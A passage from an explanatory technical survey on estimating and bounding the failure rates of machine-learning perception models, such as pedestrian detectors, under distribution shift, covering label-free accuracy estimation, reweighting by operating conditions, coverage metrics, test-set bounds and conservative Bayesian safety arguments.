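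Which method looks best may also depend on the test data. In *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025) found the nuclear norm the most reliable method, both for ranking many networks on one dataset and for following one network across many datasets. This score is high when a network's answers are both confident and spread over many classes. But in ODP-Bench it is effective on only 7 of the 29 datasets. The maker of the braking system needs to follow one network across many cities, which ODP-Bench doesn't test.

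### Confident mistakes

The correlations for CelebA and CheXpert are low or negative because the networks have learned a link that does not hold in the test images. In the CelebA training data, most blond people are women and most men have dark hair, so a network can use a person's sex as a cue for hair colour. This is a spurious correlation, a link that holds in the training data but does not define the class. Such a network may classify a blond man as "not blond" with high confidence, and thresholded confidence counts this error as a correct prediction.

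The same could happen on the road. Suppose nearly every cyclist in the maker's training images wore a helmet. In the new city, 30% of the images show cyclists without helmets, and the classifier labels them all as pedestrians with 95% confidence. If it is still 90% accurate on the other 70%, its true accuracy is 0.7 × 90% = 63%. Thresholded confidence predicts 0.7 × 90% + 30% = 93%, which is higher than the classifier's 90% accuracy at home.

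The low correlations might also arise because the CelebA test images all belong to one class, as do the CheXpert ones. Yu and colleagues checked this by testing five methods on one class at a time, using a dataset without such a strong spurious correlation. Thresholded confidence still reached a rho between 0.74 and 0.88, which suggests that the spurious correlation is the main cause.

Their check left out optimal transport, for which having only one class in the test probably does matter. Every man in the CelebA test is blond, so a perfect network would label them all blond, but blond people are a minority in the home data. Optimal transport therefore predicts a large error for the perfect network and a small one for a network that labels most of the men dark-haired.

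Each of these two datasets has only 30 models, so the estimates of rho are rough. With so few models, chance alone often produces values around 0.2 or −0.2, so the 0.052 for CheXpert means only that thresholded confidence showed no sign of working there.

### How many points the estimates are off

To judge whether a network meets a limit, the maker needs the absolute error of the estimate, which even a rho of 0.993 does not give. The table gives average errors, in percentage points, from the tests by Garg and colleagues. They first applied temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw outputs by a constant so that its average confidence better matches its accuracy on validation data.

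| Shift | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | Disagreement of two networks | Thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, artificial corruptions | 11.9 | 11.1 | 6.6 | 4.3 |
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 2.2 |
| Satellite images, other years and regions | 12.8 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Animals, same subgroups, altered or new images | 10.5 | 10.1 | 9.9 | 4.0 |
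| Animals, subgroups absent from training | 26.1 | 25.7 | 23.5 | 14.5 |

In the last row, the classes are the same as in training, but the animals belong to subgroups absent from the training data. A pedestrian classifier would have a similar problem with wheelchair users if its training images included none.

If a network's true accuracy is 80%, labelling about 110 randomly chosen images gives an estimate with an average error of 3 points, and labelling ten gives an average error of about 10. On the first four shifts in the table, thresholded confidence is about as accurate as labelling roughly 60 to 200 images. On the unseen subgroups, it is less accurate than labelling ten. Label-free estimates are therefore most useful when there are many places to compare, or when conditions change faster than annotators can work.

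The best method also varies from one shift to another. *ALSA* (Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues, 2025) compared the methods on the rebuilt ImageNet test set, where the estimates from thresholded confidence were off by 0.75 points and those from optimal transport by 9.6. On Office-31, a collection of images from three sources, thresholded confidence was off by 41.6 points and optimal transport by 11.4.

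Their own method learns reference points among the network's raw outputs, before the network converts them to probabilities. Each reference point raises or lowers the estimated chance that nearby outputs are right. In their tests, the method's average error stayed below 10 percentage points on every dataset, but it was 3.2 points on the rebuilt ImageNet set, where thresholded confidence did much better. Without labels, the maker cannot tell which of these datasets its new city resembles.

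### One threshold for each class

A single threshold can mislead when some answers are more reliable than others. Suppose the pedestrian classifier labels 900 validation images as pedestrians and gets 855 (95%) right, and labels 100 as cyclists and gets 60 (60%) right. Its overall accuracy is 91.5%. The threshold that matches this accuracy might leave 870 pedestrian answers above it but only 45 cyclist answers.

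In the new city, the classifier gives the two answers equally often, and each is as reliable as before, so the true accuracy is (95 + 60)/2 = 77.5%. With unchanged confidences, the single threshold gives an estimate of (96.7 + 45)/2 = 71%.

Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, set a separate threshold $t_c$ for each class $c$. Among the $N_c$ validation images to which the network gave that answer, the share above the threshold must equal the share $\alpha_c$ that it got right:

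$$\frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,\hat{y}_i = c}\mathbf{1}\{s(x_i) > t_c\} = \alpha_c$$

In the example, 95% of the predicted pedestrians and 60% of the predicted cyclists would then be above their thresholds, and the estimate for the new city would be correct.

Li and colleagues tested this on two sets of small photographs with very uneven class sizes and on skin images from seven outside collections. Class-specific thresholds lowered the average error of thresholded confidence from 4.4 to 3.5 points, and adding class-specific temperature scaling lowered it to 2.9. The methods still depend on the home data. When a test contained only the two rarest classes, the class-specific versions were wrong by 21.7 points on average, compared with 27.0 for the originals.

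They also estimated recall, which matters more for a braking system because it determines the miss rate. An ensemble of their best methods estimated accuracy to within 3.1 points on average in the classification tasks, but its recall estimates were off by 15.8 points. That error is too large to tell whether a network meets a 5% limit on missed pedestrians.

Li and colleagues designed the tool for changes in how images are taken, such as a new scanner. They ask users to check that the labelling rules and the population have not changed. For more severe shifts, they recommend labelling a small test sample. They say the tool can help with deployment decisions but does not replace standard validation.

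### Pixels, boxes and people without a box

In segmentation, a network labels every pixel of an image, so the same ideas apply pixel by pixel. The usual score is F1, which is twice the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by the sum of their sizes. Without labels, Li and colleagues replace the true region with the calibrated probability $\hat{p}_i$ that pixel $i$ belongs to the class. With $z_i = 1$ for pixels that the network assigned to the class and 0 for the rest, the estimate for one image is

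$$\widehat{F1} = \frac{2\sum_i z_i\,\hat{p}_i}{\sum_i z_i + \sum_i \hat{p}_i}$$

Suppose a network marks 1,000 pixels as pedestrian with an average probability of 0.9 and leaves 5,000 others unmarked with an average probability of 0.04. The expected number of pedestrian pixels is 900 + 200 = 1,100. The estimated F1 is 1,800/2,100 = 86%, and the estimated recall is 900/1,100 = 82%.

On magnetic resonance images of the heart, prostate and brain, calibrating each class separately lowered the average error in estimated F1 from 12.9 to 4.7 points for 2D images and from 15.4 to 4.7 points for 3D volumes. The gain was large because most pixels are background, which dominates any calibration that treats all classes alike. None of these tests used street scenes.

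A detector is harder to assess because it gives probabilities only for the boxes it proposes. If the probabilities are calibrated, their average over the reported boxes estimates precision. Estimating recall also requires the number of pedestrians without a reported box.

In the European test of eight detectors, the best detector did produce a box for about nine tenths of the people it missed at a high confidence threshold, but the threshold removed those boxes. The maker can estimate how many such people there are by adding up the probabilities of the discarded boxes. This method can't count the rest, who had no matching box.

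Suppose the pedestrian detector reports 1,000 boxes in the new city with an average calibrated probability of 0.95, and discards 2,000 with an average of 0.025. The expected number of pedestrians is 950 in the reported boxes and 50 in the discarded ones, so the estimated miss rate is 50/1,000 = 5%, just within the limit. If another 60 pedestrians have no box at all, the detector's output is the same, but the true miss rate is 110/1,060 = 10.4%.

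Bounding-box stability measures how much a detector's boxes move when its internal features are disturbed. The developer runs the detector normally, then again with dropout applied to those features, and matches the boxes from the two runs. The stability score is the average IoU of the matched boxes. If it falls from 0.92 at home to 0.80 in the new city, the boxes there depend on weaker evidence. To estimate mean average precision from the score, the developer must first fit a line to labelled datasets. A person whom the detector misses in both runs does not affect the score.

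A second detector can reveal some of the people the first one misses. Suppose each finds 900 pedestrians, with 850 found by both. If their misses were independent, the total would be about 900 × 900/850 = 953, and each detector would miss about 5.6%. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. But two camera-based detectors tend to miss the same people, such as those in dark clothes at night, so the true total and miss rate are probably higher. Using a lidar-based detector as the second one would give a better estimate, because its misses depend less on lighting.

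## Can performance be predicted from operating conditions?

The maker of the braking system can predict its detector's miss rate in a new city without filming there, if it has measured the detector separately by day, at night and in rain, and knows how many of the city's pedestrians the car will meet in each condition. In tests within one American dataset, such predictions were mostly within 5 percentage points of the measured result. On two datasets recorded with other cameras, they were off by about 10 points.

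### Reweighting the results by condition

The miss rates of 3% for the family car and 8% for the delivery van came from a sum of this kind. In general, if $g(c)$ is the share of pedestrians that the detector finds in condition $c$, and $p_{\text{new}}(c)$ is the share of pedestrians in the new city whom the car will meet in that condition, the prediction is

$$\text{recall}_{\text{new}} = \sum_c p_{\text{new}}(c)\, g(c)$$

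Suppose, leaving out rainy days for simplicity, that the figures are as follows.

| Condition | Detection rate | Share of test pedestrians | Share in the new city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry day | 99% | 70% | 40% |
| Dry night | 93% | 25% | 35% |
| Rainy night | 85% | 5% | 25% |

On the test images, the detector finds 0.70 × 99 + 0.25 × 93 + 0.05 × 85 = 96.8% of pedestrians. In the new city, it should find 0.40 × 99 + 0.35 × 93 + 0.25 × 85 = 93.4%. The miss rate would rise from 3.2% to 6.6%, exceeding the 5% limit.

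The shares must be of pedestrians rather than hours, because fewer people walk on a wet night. They must also be known for combinations of conditions. If half of all encounters happen at night and 30% in rain, multiplying the two gives 15% on rainy nights, but the true share could be anything from 0 to 30%.

### From a simulated robot to pedestrians

In *Dependable Neural Networks for Safety Critical Tasks*, O'Brien, Goble and colleagues (2019) call the result of this sum ML Dependability, the probability that a trained model succeeds under specified conditions. They tested the idea on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting a moving obstacle. Three numbers described each run: the obstacle's speed, its starting time and the position of the goal. They ran 100,000 random scenarios, divided the range of each number into ten intervals, and recorded the shares of successes,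 harmless failures and collisions in each of the resulting 1,000 cells. Then they changed how often different scenarios occurred, for example by making most obstacles slow. For four such changes, the predicted shares were within 2 percentage points of the results of new simulations.

The width of the cells can explain some of the remaining error. Harmless failures occurred only at obstacle speeds up to 0.80 inches per second, but the slowest cells covered speeds from 0 to 1. If slow obstacles become more common within such a cell, its old average no longer applies. O'Brien and colleagues expect finer cells to help. They also point out that images are harder, because countless different images fit a description such as "a tree in the rain", while three numbers describe the robot's situation completely.

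Two years later, in *Network Generalization Prediction for Safety Critical Tasks in Novel Operating Domains*, O'Brien, Medoff and colleagues (2021) applied the same sum to pedestrian detection. They tested a ready-made Faster R-CNN detector on 10,000 images from the Berkeley Deep Drive dataset, which was filmed across the United States, and used the other 70,000 images to define new conditions.

Their list of possible conditions included weather, time of day, type of scene, image brightness, the number of people in view and whether the pedestrian was in the road. Using all of them would have left most combinations without any test images, so they picked a few by a greedy method. If $L$ records whether the detector missed a pedestrian and $S$ is the set of conditions already chosen, each remaining condition $C_j$ gets the score

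$$I(C_j; L) - \sum_{s \in S} I(C_j; C_s)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reveals about another. The first term rewards conditions that help to predict misses, and the second penalises overlap with earlier choices. The penalty can be too strong. Suppose time of day gives 0.04 bits of information about misses but shares 0.5 bits with brightness, which is already on the list. It scores −0.46, while a coin toss, which predicts nothing, scores 0 and ranks higher.

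O'Brien and colleagues split the test images into random halves 50 times and predicted the miss rate on one half from the other, using between one and six conditions. For any combination of conditions without test examples, they assumed that the detector would miss every pedestrian. Using three conditions worked best, with an average error of 0.63 percentage points. These were brightness in ten levels, whether the pedestrian was in the road, and three types of scene, which make 60 combinations.

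They then predicted recall for small and large groups of people by day and at night. For pedestrians off the road, the error was 0.5 to 2 percentage points according to their summary, but up to 2.5 in the detailed results. For pedestrians in the road, it was 2 to 5 points, apart from large groups at night, which appeared in only one image. These predictions are useful because the errors are small compared with the range of measured recall, which was 47% to 87%.

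Every prediction for people in the road was too low. Only 484 of the test pedestrians were in the road and 11,169 were off it, so the 30 in-road combinations had an average of 16 people each, and some had none. Assuming that the detector misses everyone in an untested combination is cautious, but it can make a good detector look worse than it is.

### Keeping track of thin evidence

*CUBICS*, by Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), is a framework that uses the same kind of sum but also records how much evidence there is for each condition. By default, it adds two imaginary pedestrians to each count, one found and one missed. It measures uncertainty as the share of imaginary pedestrians in the total. The table shows results for a newer detector, YOLOv12, on the Berkeley validation images.

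| Situation | Found | Missed | Estimated detection rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.01% |
| Clear day | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.05% |
| Rainy night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.5% |
| Fog at dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 8.3% |

In fog at dawn or dusk, for example, the estimate is (5 + 1)/(22 + 2) = 25%, and the uncertainty is 2/24 = 8.3%. The overall figure hides both this low detection rate and the small number of people it is based on. When Herd and colleagues recombined the situations according to how often they occurred in the same images, they got 65.3% again, but with 21 times the uncertainty. The method did show where more test images were needed.

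The maker may not always know which condition applied. If the weather data give an 80% chance that it was raining when the detector missed someone, CUBICS adds 0.8 of a miss to the count for rain and 0.2 to the count for dry weather. Assigning results to the wrong condition makes the conditions look more alike. When Herd and colleagues deliberately assigned clear-day results to fog, the estimate for fog rose, and even a few wrong entries had a visible effect.

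The two methods differ most when a condition has no test data. Suppose 10% of pedestrians in the new city appear in such a condition. The rule that assumes the detector misses all of them adds 10 percentage points to the predicted miss rate, while CUBICS, which starts from a default of 50%, would add 5. Neither number is a measurement, so a maker whose predicted miss rate is close to its limit would have to test that condition.

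### Counting which conditions the data include

A coverage measure shows which conditions are missing from a dataset. Counting every combination soon becomes hopeless, since 40 yes-or-no conditions have over a trillion combinations. Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks*, therefore count pairs of conditions:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{pairs of conditions that occur in the data}}{\text{all possible pairs of conditions}}$$

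Suppose the maker sorts its images by time (day or night), weather (dry or rain) and pedestrian (walking or in a wheelchair). There are eight full combinations. Time and weather form four pairs, as do time and pedestrian, and weather and pedestrian, for 12 in total. The following four images cover all 12.

| Image | Time | Weather | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Dry | Walking |
| 2 | Day | Rain | Wheelchair |
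| 3 | Night | Dry | Wheelchair |
| 4 | Night | Rain | Walking |

The coverage is 100%, but no image shows a wheelchair user on a rainy night. The reweighting sum requires a detection rate for every full combination that occurs in the new city, and these images cover only four of the eight.

Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg (2018) built the measure into *nn-dependability-kit*, a free software toolbox. In their example, six photographs of one stretch of German motorway cover 6 of the 72 full combinations of weather, time of day, lane, curve and road surface, but 32 of the 57 pairs of conditions. The program also suggests what to photograph next, in this case a cloudy night on a dry right-hand bend in the inner lane, which would add seven pairs. Users can exclude impossible pairs, such as sunshine at night, which otherwise keep the score below 100%.

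Coverage is calculated only from the descriptions of the images, not from the detector's answers, so it does not measure accuracy. A detector that finds all four pedestrians in the table has the same coverage as one that finds none. A single image is also enough to cover a pair, although it provides almost no evidence of how often the detector fails for that pair. Cheng and colleagues propose separate measures of performance, either for each scenario or with a deduction for missing scenarios.

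They also define a version that counts which on-off combinations have occurred for each pair of a network's internal units. A layer of 256 units has 130,560 such combinations, compared with 2^256 on-off patterns for the whole layer. This score does depend on the network, but still not on whether the network's answers are right.

### Dividing the inputs themselves into cells

Two images taken under the same conditions can differ slightly, and a small difference is sometimes enough to change a network's answer. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, therefore divide the space of all possible inputs into cells so small that every input in a cell should have the same right answer. If $Op_i$ is the probability that the next input falls in cell $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is the share of inputs in that cell that the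 network gets wrong, the probability of an error on the next input is

$$\lambda = \sum_i Op_i\, \lambda_i$$

This is the earlier sum, taken over cells instead of conditions. The $Op_i$ make up the operational profile, and the $\lambda_i$ measure local robustness, meaning how reliably the network's answer stays correct when the input changes slightly.

Their first example classifies points in a square with sides of length 1. The closest two points with different labels are about 0.004 apart, so they use cells 0.004 wide, which gives 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells. They estimate $Op_i$ by smoothing the positions of the collected points, which requires no labels. To estimate $\lambda_i$, they draw random points in each cell and count the wrong answers. Each cell takes the label of the labelled point it contains or, if it is empty, the network's most common answer there.

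The resulting error estimate is 0.49%, but the network's test error is 1.8%. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to the network's robustness. But if the test points follow the operational profile, both numbers estimate the same probability, so at least one must be quite inaccurate. The treatment of empty cells is a likely cause of the difference. If the network consistently gives the wrong answer in an empty cell, the method takes that answer as correct and counts no errors.

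The stated upper bound at 97.5% confidence is also only 0.49%. The paper's own formula and tabulated variance give about 0.9%, which is still half the test error.

For images, the main problem is the number of cells. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, and dividing each pixel's range into just two levels would give about $10^{236}$ cells. Zhao and colleagues used another network to compress each digit to 8 numbers and each CIFAR-10 photograph to 16, and examined only the most common cells. A maker could examine cells that account for 99% of the operational profile and assume that the network is always wrong in the rest, which would add one percentage point to the error estimate.

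The estimates for images were higher than the test errors: 3.7% against 2.4% for the digits, and 23.4% against 8.5% for the photographs. These networks are less robust, so small changes to the pixels often alter their answers. But the method assumes that all small changes within a cell are equally likely, and a real camera may rarely produce the ones that cause errors. So it is unclear whether 23.4% is a better forecast than 8.5%.

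Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, replace the full set of cells with a sample. They estimate how common each collected image is in the compressed space, pick $k$ of the images at random, and test the network on small changes to each. With $w_i$ as the estimated frequency, the result is

$$\hat{\lambda} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i \lambda_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i}$$

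This makes the calculation feasible, but every region it tests surrounds an image that someone has already collected. If the maker has no images of wheelchair users, none of the regions will contain one. Dong and colleagues also treat the choice of the $k$ regions as the main source of uncertainty. They neglect errors in the frequency estimates, which are hard to get right for images.

### Proving what happens between two tested conditions

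Fog comes in every density, but a test can include only a few. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, try to cover the densities in between with a proof. They worked with small networks that steer a simulated car directly from camera images, not with detectors. At many points along a road, they rendered the same view in clear weather and in a second condition, such as fog, and blended the two images:

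$$x(s) = x_{\text{clear}} + s\,(x_{\text{fog}} - x_{\text{clear}}), \qquad 0 \leq s \leq 1$$

A network can perform well at both ends of this range and badly in the middle. Suppose its steering error is $2\max(0, s) - 4\max(0, s - 0.5)$. The error is 0 in clear weather ($s = 0$) and in full fog ($s = 1$), but 1 at half strength ($s = 0.5$).

Bound propagation can rule out such surprises. It passes the whole range of $s$ through the network and computes limits that the output cannot exceed. In the example, each of the two terms lies between 0 and 2, so the error lies between −2 and 2. These limits are correct but loose, since the true range is 0 to 1. Dividing the range of $s$ into four equal pieces and taking the lowest and highest limits across the pieces narrows the result to between −0.5 and 1.5. Ghalan and colleagues used a tighter method and divided the range into 16 pieces at each point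 on the road.

They averaged the change in steering along the road and compared it with a tolerance, the steady change that would take the car out of its lane in 1.85 seconds. On a simulated urban road, a network trained only in clear weather had an average change of 0.69 times the tolerance in full-strength fog, but 1.01 times in fog at 41% strength. With a low sun, the figures were 0.37 at full strength and 1.87 at 60%. The network would have passed in both conditions if they had tested only the full-strength images.

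The car left its lane in both cases, which Ghalan and colleagues attribute to the failures at intermediate strength. But those failures cannot explain why the car left its lane, because the simulated drives used full strength, where the calculated change was within tolerance. The researchers have not yet driven the car at the intermediate strengths, and they describe the evidence for failures between test cases as preliminary.

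The method can also reject networks that drive well. A network trained in all the conditions stayed in its lane on the urban road in fog and at night, but failed the proof. The proof allows the strength to change arbitrarily from one point on the road to the next, and some of these changes would push the steering beyond the tolerance. On a simulated highway, the proof and the drives agreed in every case.

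A half-strength blend may also differ from what a camera would record in half as much fog. Ghalan and colleagues first tried a mathematical model of fog. Its images looked much like the simulator's, but the network reacted far more strongly to them. A proof about blended images therefore applies to real fog only if the network responds the same way to blended images and real foggy ones.

### Do the listed conditions include everything that matters?

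The reweighting sum is correct if the detection rate within each condition is the same in the new city as in the test. The rates match if the list of conditions includes everything that affects detection, or if whatever it leaves out is equally common within each condition in both places.

Suppose the 85% detection rate on rainy nights is an average of 95% for people under street lamps and 75% for people in the dark, with equal numbers of each in the test. In the new city, only 20% are under street lamps, so the rainy-night rate there is 0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 75 = 79%. Overall recall is then 91.9% instead of the predicted 93.4%, and the miss rate is 8.1% instead of 6.6%. The maker could not detect this error from its table of conditions.

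The CUBICS results suggest that lists of operating conditions often omit important causes of failure. On clear days, the detector missed 35% of people, about the same as overall, so most of its misses must have causes other than bad weather or darkness. Likely causes are people being far away or hidden behind other objects. O'Brien and colleagues found that recall was about 20 points higher for people in the road than for those off it, and noted that people in the road tend to be closer to the car. Weather was not among their six highest-ranked conditions.

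O'Brien and colleagues also tested the assumption by using their Berkeley results to predict recall on two other datasets. JAAD was filmed in North America and Europe, and Cityscapes in German cities by day and in fair weather. The predictions were about 10 points too low for JAAD and about 10 points too high for Cityscapes. They had expected such an error because the cameras and their mounting differed, and neither was on the list of conditions. An error of 10 points whose direction isn't known in advance is too large for checking a 5% limit, although they call the results promising.

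The test on random halves of the Berkeley images, which gave an error of 0.63 points, did not reveal this. Both halves came from the same dataset, so anything missing from the list was about equally common in each. The maker would have the same problem if it checked its predictions only on images from its home city.

A better check is to label some images from the new city that share a single condition. If the table gives 85% for rainy nights, a random sample of 400 pedestrians should give a rate within about 3.5 points of that. A rate of 79% would mean something else has changed. The maker could then add street lighting to its list, but splitting every condition into lit and unlit would double the number of combinations. In the Berkeley test, which had 484 in-road pedestrians, the average would fall from 16 per combination to 8.

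Herd and colleagues acknowledge that their overall estimate assumes a complete list of situations, and that all scenario-based methods share this limitation. A list cannot include conditions that nobody has thought of. If electric scooters appear in the new city after the maker draws up its list, their riders will be counted under "dry day" or "rainy night" with everyone else, and the predicted miss rate will stay the same however many of these riders the detector misses.

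## How much testing does a failure-rate claim need?

If a detector finds all of $n$ independently chosen pedestrians, its maker can claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about $3/n$. Checking the 5% limit takes about 60 pedestrians, and a limit of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. Real tests need many more, because detectors miss some people and because images from the same clip provide almost the same evidence. Testing before release cannot supply the evidence needed for events as rare as road deaths.

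### From a count of misses to a limit

A detector with a true miss rate of $p$ finds all $n$ pedestrians with probability $(1-p)^n$. The upper limit is the miss rate at which this probability has fallen to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If the detector misses $k$ people, the limit is the $p$ that solves

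$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i} p^i (1-p)^{n-i} = 0.05$$

This is the exact binomial limit, or test-set bound. Langford's *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (2005) argues that researchers should report classification results this way. Unlike a PAC-Bayes bound, this bound does not depend on the network's size or training. The table shows how many pedestrians the maker needs at 95% confidence.

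| Misses in the test | Pedestrians for a 5% limit | Pedestrians for a limit of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 93 | 47,400 |
| 2 | 124 | 63,000 |
| 5 | 208 | 105,000 |
| 10 | 336 | 170,000 |

A single miss raises the requirement by more than half. The maker also has to fix the number of pedestrians before the test. Suppose it plans to test 59, and to go on to 93 if the detector misses one of them. A detector with a true miss rate of 5% then has two chances to pass, and its probability of passing is 7.5% instead of 5%.

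For a detector that misses 3% of the people in the test, the upper confidence limit on the miss rate is 7.6% after 100 pedestrians, 4.8% after 400 and 3.5% after 4,000. So 400 pedestrians can be just enough to show a miss rate below 5%. But a detector with a true miss rate of 3% would fail that test by chance about four times in ten, so a maker who wants to avoid this needs a larger sample.

### Why 100,000 frames can count as 1,000

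All of these numbers apply only if the trials are independent. Consecutive video frames are not independent, because a detector that misses someone in one frame will probably miss them in the next.

Suppose the maker has $N$ frames in clips of $m$ frames each, and the correlation between the results for any two frames of a clip is $\rho$. The variance of the average result is then $1 + (m-1)\rho$ times what it would be for independent frames. Dividing by this factor gives the effective sample size, the number of independent frames that would carry the same information. For 100,000 frames in 500 clips of 200, with a correlation of 0.5,

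$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho} = \frac{100{,}000}{1 + 199 \times 0.5} \approx 1{,}000$$

Each clip is worth about two independent frames, so if the detector made no mistakes, the upper limit on its failure rate would be about 0.3% per frame, not 0.003%. Making the clips twice as long would add almost nothing, so the maker has to film more people in more places.

The correction also needs a value for $\rho$, which nobody can estimate from a test without misses. A cautious maker would therefore count each clip as one trial, which gives an upper bound of 3/500 = 0.6%. This caution is reasonable because a detector that misses the pedestrian in every frame of 0.5% of clips, and is perfect in the rest, has about an 8% chance of getting through 500 clips without a miss. Treating the 100,000 frames as independent would put that chance at practically zero.

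In their safety framework for neural networks, Zhao and colleagues list the independence of successive demands as an open problem. They report a belief that dependence has a negligible effect when failures are rare or absent, but call for further studies. That may be true of a shutdown system with months between demands, but it is clearly false for video frames. Treating a whole encounter with a pedestrian as one demand removes the dependence between frames, although encounters on the same street on the same evening can still be similar.

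### The mileage calculation

The same arithmetic gives much larger numbers for whole vehicles. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far fully autonomous cars would have to drive to show that they were as safe as human drivers. The US had 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles driven in 2013. The table gives the miles needed at 95% confidence.

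| What the test should show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, with no failures in the test | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate below the human rate, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The first row uses the rule of three again: $3/(1.09 \times 10^{-8})$ is about 275 million. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far. The second row is larger because the estimate isn't precise enough until about 96 deaths have been observed. The third row requires an 80% chance that the test detects the improvement. A 50% chance would require 5 billion miles. If the cars were only 5% safer than people, an 80% chance would require 215 billion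 miles, or nearly 10,000 years for the same fleet.

These figures come from a model in which every mile has the same probability of a failure, whatever happened in earlier miles. The software and the driving conditions must therefore stay the same for the whole test, which no developer would accept for 12.5 years. To get the smallest possible number of miles, Kalra and Paddock also treat the human rate as exactly known, although it fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. Lowering the confidence to 50%, which they say the car industry sometimes uses for components, would reduce the first figure to about 64 million miles.

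Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers cannot establish safety by test-driving alone. Deaths occur tens of millions of miles apart, but a car in town meets pedestrians every few minutes, so developers can still test how often a perception module misses them. They then need a separate argument to get from that miss rate to a death rate.

### Adding evidence from before the test

The 95% confidence in these calculations means that if the failure rate were above the limit, a result this good would occur in at most 5% of tests. It is not the probability that the car is safe. A Bayesian calculation does give a probability that the failure rate is below the limit, but it needs a prior, a distribution over possible failure rates that describes what the assessor believed before the test. When a test produces few failures or none, the answer depends heavily on the prior. Choosing a prior for mathematical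 convenience may make the result more optimistic than the evidence supports.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing safety-critical systems from operational testing*, develop a method called conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only a prior confidence $\theta$ that the failure rate is at most some target $\epsilon$, and a lower bound on the failure rate that no real vehicle could beat. Many priors fit these two inputs, and the method uses the one that gives the lowest confidence after the test.

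If the test has no failures and the required limit is $p$, this least favourable prior puts probability $\theta$ on a rate of exactly $\epsilon$ and the rest on a rate just above $p$. In other words, a good system is no better than its target, and a bad one is only just bad enough to be unacceptable, which makes it as hard as possible to detect. After $n$ trials without failure, the confidence that the rate is within the limit is at least

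$$\frac{\theta\,(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta\,(1-\epsilon)^n + (1-\theta)\,(1-p)^n}$$

Suppose the maker of the braking system is 80% confident, from earlier detectors built in the same way, that the miss rate is at most 1%. The maker then needs 38 pedestrians without a miss, instead of 59, for the formula to give 95% confidence in the 5% limit. If its prior confidence is only 20%, it needs about 105.

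For cars, Zhao and colleagues set the target at a hundredth of the human death rate. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the cars meet this target needs 69 million miles without a death to conclude that they are at least as safe as human drivers, compared with 275 million in the RAND report. An assessor who starts out 10% confident needs 476 million. No amount of driving without deaths can support a claim that the rate is below the target, because the assessor's prior doesn't specify how likely lower rates are.

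The obvious weakness is the reliance on prior confidence. Anyone who starts with 95% confidence in the target needs no testing to claim 95% confidence in the looser limit. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the prior confidence on how many similar systems, verified in a similar way, turned out to be free of safety faults. Their example relies on simple backup systems without machine learning, which engineers can verify by ordinary methods. High prior confidence is harder to justify for a pedestrian detector with no such backup.

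Conservative inference requires many more miles once failures occur. To claim a rate 20% below the human one after 43 deaths, an assessor with a uniform prior, which treats all rates as equally likely, needs 6.4 billion miles. Conservative inference needs 79 billion, even with 90% prior confidence. The least favourable prior now puts the good cars at the floor of $10^{-15}$ deaths per mile, where 43 deaths would be almost impossible, so the deaths become strong evidence that the cars are bad. With a floor of $10^{-12}$, the same formula gives about 45 billion miles. Zhao and colleagues defend the extra miles on grounds of public safety, but much of the difference comes from the choice of floor, which has little to do with how the cars drive.

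They also extend the method to a move from one city to another. Suppose the cars have driven 69 million miles without a death in city A, and the assessor is 99% confident that they are at least as safe in city B. The cars then need another 19 million miles in B. If that confidence is 80%, they need 170 million, more than they needed in A, because the assessor's strong prior belief was about A and the belief that B is no worse is weaker. Beyond a certain point, more miles without a death in A increase the number needed in B. A nearly perfect record in A makes it more plausible that A is exceptionally easy, in which case the record is little evidence about B.

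### Where the prior fits in a safety case

Zhao and colleagues use this inference in a two-step safety case. Evidence from the network's development first gives some confidence in a bound on the generalisation error. Failure-free operation then raises that confidence to the level the surrounding system requires.

Their example of the first step uses proofs of robustness. Suppose a program proves that the network's answer stays the same within a certain distance of each tested input, and that these regions cover 99% of the inputs, weighted by how often they occur. If the answers at the tested inputs are right and every input in a region has the same true label as the tested input, the error is at most 1%. An assessor with 80% confidence in those assumptions and in the program would use $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\theta = 0.8$ in the formula.

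The example works for inputs along a line. For camera images, the proven regions would cover a negligible share of what the camera can record, so the prior would have to come from somewhere else. Zhao and colleagues admit that nobody has a rigorous way to turn most development activities into a number, and they expect people to use expert judgement and records of past networks instead. The argument also holds only if the network and its operational profile stay fixed.

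### Obstacle detection on freight trains

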